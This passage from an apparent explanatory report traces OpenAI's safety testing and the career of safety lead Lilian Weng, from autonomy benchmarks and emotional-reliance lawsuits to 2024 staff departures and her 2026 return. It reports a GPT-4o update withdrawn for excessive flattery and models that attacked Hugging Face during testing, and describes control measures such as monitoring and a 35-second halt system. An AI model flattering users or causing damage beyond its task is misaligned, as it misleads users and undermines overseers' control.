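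More recent results are harder to compare. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, but counts the best of three runs. *MLE-World* (2026) shows that ranking agents by medals can also be misleading. In its tests on 17 competitions, one competition accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals. The AIDE agent won gold twice as often as the Fusion agent, but Fusion submitted valid work more often and placed higher on average.

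The rise in score from 17% to 61% in about 16 months is more useful as an early warning that models were approaching high autonomy, as the 2023 framework defined it. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model had reached that level, because a Kaggle competition supplies the data and the measure of success, while the framework's definition required open-ended work on a company's own code.

### Emotional reliance

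On 26 September 2023, the day after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to talk, Weng wrote on X that she had had an emotional conversation with it about stress and work-life balance, and had felt "heard & warm". She had never tried therapy, she wrote, "but this is probably it?" She encouraged others to try talking to ChatGPT, especially if they used it only for work.

Many people objected. Cher Scarlett, a software developer, replied that therapy is hard work meant to improve mental health. Others compared Weng's conversation to the ones people had with ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions. Some of those users came to confide in it. Weng was describing her own experience and did not claim that ChatGPT could treat an illness. But she was OpenAI's head of safety systems, so her recommendation could reassure people about a use the company had not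 shown to be safe.

Eleven months later, OpenAI warned about this kind of attachment in the GPT-4o card. During testing, some users had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought a humanlike voice might make people trust the model too much, and that relationships with it might reduce their need for other people, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It described the cases it had seen as apparently harmless and promised more research.

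The risk of users becoming dependent on a model did not fit the release procedure. It was not among the framework's four categories, so it had no score or threshold. Red teamers look for bad answers, but a person can become dependent through months of answers that each seem kind and reasonable, which testers can't observe in a short test before launch.

OpenAI began to publish data in 2025. In March it reported a four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though this may be because lonely people use it more. In October the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, each figure is about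 1.2 million people.

The tests could miss such problems, as an update to GPT-4o showed in April 2025. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it had no specific test for flattery.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to encourage dependence and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides, and in January 2026 the mother of a 40-year-old Colorado man filed another. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking but denied causing Raine's death, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

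The lawsuits' claim about testing time is based on the 2024 dispute. However, longer preparedness testing would probably not have prevented these harms, because those tests did not cover emotional reliance. Studies of people using the model for weeks would have been more useful. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases, more than a year after warning about it in the GPT-4o system card.

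### Release testing since 2025

OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months after Weng left. Under the 2023 rules, staff had to bring a dangerous model's score down to medium before release. Under the revision, OpenAI can release a model with high capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model with critical capability needs safeguards even during development. The company also stopped using the framework to track persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, and left it to other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning.

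Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test versions fine-tuned for dangerous work, Obsolete reported. Under the framework, testing those versions was how OpenAI would find the worst a model could do. OpenAI had also become less consistent about publishing safety reports when it released models. It released its research tool, Deep Research, weeks before the safety report, and released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Heidecke defended the faster reviews of this period, telling reporters that automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

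In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it considered the original 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

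The attack had exposed a limit of testing before release, since the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company planned to release next. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

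OpenAI set out its current procedure in November 2026, in "Managing frontier AI risk". A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company also requires *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

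A safety case could have made a difference to o1-preview. In 2024 the model could pass because no test had shown it to be high risk. Under the new procedure, staff would have to argue that novices could not use it to make a biological weapon, and the unfinished laboratory test would be an obvious gap in that argument. But a safety case would not remove the pressure that GPT-4o's testers described, because reviewers can also run out of time before a launch.

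## Leaving OpenAI in November 2024

On 8 November 2024, three months after her promotion to vice president, Weng announced on X that she was leaving OpenAI. She published a farewell letter to her colleagues and gave 15 November as her last day.

### The farewell letter

The only reason Weng gave for leaving was that she had learned a lot in almost seven years and was ready for a reset and something new, which she didn't specify. Most of the letter describes her jobs at OpenAI, from the robot hand to the safety systems team. In the translated excerpts that VOI published, she wrote that she was very proud of everyone on that team and firmly believed it would continue to grow. She described OpenAI as expanding rapidly and wished everyone there well.

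Weng did not criticize the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company appreciated her safety research and was confident that the safety systems team would keep playing a key role.

### The Bilibili talk

Shortly before the announcement, Weng gave a talk in Chinese at a science evening held by Bilibili, a Chinese video site. DataFunTalk's *OpenAI VP Lilian Weng Departs and Shares Full AI Safety Talk Transcript* translates the talk's title as "AI Safety and the Way of 'Cultivation'". She told a general audience that AI safety was everyone's responsibility, not just researchers'. She gave medical datasets skewed by gender as an example of biased data. She compared reinforcement learning from human feedback to training a dog, and alignment to the headband worn by Sun Wukong, the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, which his master can tighten to control him.

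Weng called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could exploit it maliciously, according to tech360.tv's *OpenAI Safety Executive Advocates for Responsible AI Development at Bilibili Event* (2024). She avoided talking about OpenAI or the rivalry between the United States and China, perhaps partly because OpenAI does not offer its services in China.

Neither account mentions any hint that she was about to leave. She was unlikely to criticize her employer in an introductory talk for the public, so the lack of criticism there means little.

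### The departures of 2024 and the reasons people gave

Weng was one of many people who left OpenAI in 2024. The table lists the best-known departures among its leaders and its safety and policy staff. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Date in 2024 | Person | Post | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it | Protest |
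| Mid-May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and co-head of superalignment | No clear reason; he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | None given |
| Mid-May | Jan Leike | Co-head of superalignment | Safety had come second to products | Protest |
| August | John Schulman | Co-founder and head of alignment science | To focus more on AI safety, at Anthropic | Other work |
| 25 September | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | To make time for her "own exploration" | Other work |
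| 23 October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | To research and speak with fewer constraints | Other work, with some criticism |
| 8 November | Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | A reset and something new | Other work |
| 13 November | Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | He found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world | Other work, with some criticism |
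| Late November | Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher | She saw no place at OpenAI to continue her work | Other work, with some criticism |

Leike, who had led the same team as Sutskever, made the plainest protest. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he left within hours of Sutskever. He then wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) compared this with Sutskever's announcement, which said nearly the opposite, that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

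Kokotajlo's doubts began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, and three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

Schulman's case shows that a person's choice of new employer does not prove they had a complaint about the old one. He moved to Anthropic, a rival with a reputation for caution, to work on alignment, but said in his announcement that he was not leaving because of any lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

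Murati's reason for leaving was as general as Weng's. "I want to create the time and space to do my own exploration," she wrote in a statement quoted in O'Brien's *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (2024). She also praised her colleagues for bringing safety research "from the theoretical realm into practical applications", according to Shacknews' *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati is leaving the AI company* (2024). That fairly describes what Weng's team did.

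Ngo wrote to his colleagues that he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months". He added that his concerns were not his only reason for leaving and that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He planned to do mostly independent research.

DataFunTalk's article on Weng's resignation attributes Leike's complaint about products and safety culture to Sutskever and Brundage too. But Sutskever had said he was confident in OpenAI, and Brundage mostly criticized AI companies in general.

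Some of the departures were also connected. Five of the nine people in the table came from two teams, both of which OpenAI dissolved that year. Sutskever and Leike ran the superalignment team together. On the other team, Brundage was Ngo's boss and worked closely with Campbell. When a team loses its leader and is then dissolved, several people may leave for the same reason.

### How the superalignment and AGI readiness teams ended

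On 17 May 2024, days after both leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned, Bloomberg reported that the company had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. According to Kokotajlo, some of the remaining members moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

The AGI readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how the company and society should prepare for AGI, lasted until October. Brundage announced its end and his own departure in the same post. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the company distributed the rest of the staff among other teams.

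Brundage complained that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he no longer worked for an AI company, because they tend to dismiss the industry's warnings as hype. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, and added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

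The break was friendly. Altman commented on a draft of the post. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. A spokesperson said the company was excited to follow his work.

Meyer also suggested a more ordinary motive, though Brundage did not give it himself. Brundage had once worked on safety testing and current policy, but his job had narrowed as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and losing his economists may have finally led him to leave.

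The breakup of her team largely ended Campbell's work on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. She told colleagues it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue. She also asked them to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

OpenAI kept Weng's safety systems team, appointed a successor to lead it and later moved more safety work into it. The two teams OpenAI disbanded had both worked on future AI, whereas hers worked on models the company was selling.

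### Why 16 and 80 can both be right

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. Less than three months later, Weng wrote in her farewell letter that safety systems had more than 80 people.

These numbers are compatible because Kokotajlo counted people trying to prevent a future, much more capable AI from causing a catastrophe, while Weng counted everyone on a team that mainly made current models safe to use.

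Both trends could occur at once if, hypothetically, Weng's team grew from 60 people to 80 while Kokotajlo's group shrank, and nobody belonged to both.

| | AGI safety | Safety of current models | Total | AGI safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 60 | 90 | 33% |
| After | 16 | 80 | 96 | 17% |

OpenAI would then have more safety staff than before, and the share working on AGI would have halved. The figure of 60 is invented, and without the team's real size at the start of 2024, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI's total safety staff grew or shrank.

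Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for information about later departures. His count also covered only the original 30 people and left out anyone OpenAI had hired since, so more than 16 people may have been working on AGI safety in August.

The two kinds of work also overlap. Goldman's list of those who had left includes Todor Markov, who shared the main credit with Weng for the paper on the moderation classifier. She also pointed out that researchers worried about AGI had developed some of the best ways to control current models, such as methods that keep them from writing malware. If so, losing those researchers could eventually weaken work like Weng's too.

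In October Meyer broadened the figure, writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, without the restriction to AGI. Fourteen people were nearly half of Kokotajlo's group, but they could not have been half of all safety staff if Weng's team had close to 80 people at the time.

OpenAI did not give Goldman its own number. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The statement did not address Kokotajlo's complaint, which was about preparation for systems that did not exist yet.

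How much the loss matters depends on how close and how dangerous AGI is. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that AGI was decades away and that people worried about it exaggerated the danger. On their view, a company would make better use of its staff by moving them from AGI safety to the faults of current models. Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI, in which case the same move would be reckless.

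### Whether her exit points to a decline in safety

Journalists quickly connected Weng's resignation to other departures from OpenAI. Transformer included her in "a long list of departures of safety-minded employees", which could easily lead readers to conclude that she left because OpenAI was neglecting safety.

The timing gives that conclusion some support. Rafieyan had written in a profile that OpenAI was consolidating safety research under Weng and that her role was likely to become even more important. Weng left within months of gaining that authority. She may have found that the title brought less power than she expected. It is equally possible that the job was bigger than she wanted.

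Her colleagues' complaints also make it more plausible that Weng had a grievance she didn't disclose. Kokotajlo and Brundage separately described growing restrictions on publishing research about AI risk. Some GPT-4o testers said they had too little time, and Weng, who was head of safety systems when that model came out, would have known whether they were right.

But Weng's team does not seem to have had the same trouble publishing. In 2024 she and her colleagues published papers on refusals, the instruction hierarchy and MLE-bench, and OpenAI published system cards that reported embarrassing failures. This work helped the company sell its models, because customers want a model that follows their instructions and doesn't produce harmful text. A shift towards products threatened superalignment much more than it threatened safety systems. Leike's complaint is therefore weak evidence of what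 Weng thought.

Her silence is harder to interpret. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quoted, described an exit agreement that barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company for life. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. Soon afterwards, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

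OpenAI announced later in May that it would drop the ban on criticism, so the ban probably did not apply to Weng in November. Ngo and Campbell criticized the company when they left that month, and Weng could most likely have done the same, at least in general terms.

People still have reasons to be discreet about a former employer. They may own its shares, need its goodwill or want to protect friends who work there. Some also wait before speaking out. Steven Adler, who also left in mid-November 2024, did not publicly call the race to AGI a very risky gamble until January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A polite letter is therefore only modest evidence that its writer was content. Weng's statement that she was confident in her team is some further evidence, because politeness didn't require it, but she was unlikely to tell 80 colleagues that she expected them to fail.

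Weng said that after nearly seven years she wanted to do something else, and this is the simplest explanation for her exit. Concern about safety may have contributed, but nobody has produced a statement, a document or a colleague's account to support that, so the evidence does not justify treating her exit as a protest.

Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment. The most useful would be:

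- records of whether she had asked for more staff, computing power or testing time, and what management answered
- the size and budget of safety systems at the start and end of 2024
- the date when she and Murati first discussed starting a company
- testimony from people who worked with her that autumn

Her departure could also have harmed safety, whatever her reasons were. OpenAI lost the person who had built the team and knew how it worked, a few weeks after Brundage left and three months after Schulman did. GPT-4o's testers had already described pressure to shorten testing in May 2024, when Weng was in charge, so her absence can't have been the original cause of the later complaints about it.

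Turnover continued after Weng left. Andrea Vallone, with whom Weng had proposed using GPT-4 for moderation, led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. The site compared the job of safety leader at OpenAI to being the drummer in Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. Such steady turnover is a problem for work that depends on experience, even if each person leaves for a different reason.

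### Thinking Machines Lab

In February 2025 Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with Weng and four others. They included Schulman, who had spent only about half a year at Anthropic, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had also worked at OpenAI. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.

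This makes a personal explanation for Weng's exit more likely. Murati had left OpenAI six weeks before Weng announced her departure, and people often resign to start a company with colleagues they trust. If the two were already discussing a company in November 2024, the "something new" in the letter may have been a specific plan. No account gives a date for the start of those talks.

Her next job makes it seem less likely that she left in protest over safety. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Brundage planned to join or found a nonprofit, but Weng helped start a general AI company that would compete with OpenAI and release a model for anyone to download. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but Ramesh does not describe safety research as its main business.

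By May 2026, 13 of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had left, including three of the six co-founders, while Meta and OpenAI offered huge pay packages, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. That is 31% in about 15 months, with no reported revolt over safety. Kokotajlo's group had lost 47% in well under a year, though both groups are small, so the comparison is rough. Ordinary competition for researchers could explain a good part of OpenAI's losses in 2024, but probably not all of them, especially since several people who left gave other reasons.

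### The return to OpenAI in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines because of her health. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before. In her note, which The Next Web quoted, she blamed constant stress and a workload that had become more than her body could take. She had tried to rest while the company hurried to finish Inkling, its first open-weight model, but had felt guilty about resting. She considered a narrower job there, decided it would not suit her, and said she wanted work that was "more predictable" and "scoped".

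The next day OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back to work on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). Ramesh reported that she would lead a research team on it. The Next Web and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) say only that she would work on the subject, so her exact position is unclear. Zoph and Metz had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year.

The Next Web doubted that this would be the calmer job she wanted, because AI companies are racing to achieve recursive self-improvement. Ramesh thought a specialized role would have clearer limits than a founder's. Both could be right, because a researcher can work on an urgent problem without having to raise money, hire staff and answer for a whole company.

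Axios treated the move as part of a wider pattern. Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Researchers who change companies often want more pay, shares before a stock market listing, computing power or influence over what the company builds. Some also fear that AI will soon do much of their work and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. None of the reports shows whether any of these reasons mattered to Weng.

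Her return is further evidence against a bitter break in 2024. Someone who resigned because she thought OpenAI was dangerously careless would be less likely to go back, and even less likely to help it automate AI research. The evidence is weak, though, because both she and the company had changed in the 20 months she was away. She might have left with doubts and later decided she could do more from inside, or that other companies were no better.

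Weng now works on making AI better at AI research. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI followed while she was responsible for safety, a model that could do such research entirely on its own counted as a critical risk. She evidently thinks OpenAI can pursue this work, but none of the accounts of her return quotes her on the risks or how the company should control them.

Also in July 2026, Heidecke announced that he was leaving Weng's old post as head of safety systems. Weng took a research job instead, and no report says whether the company offered her the old post.
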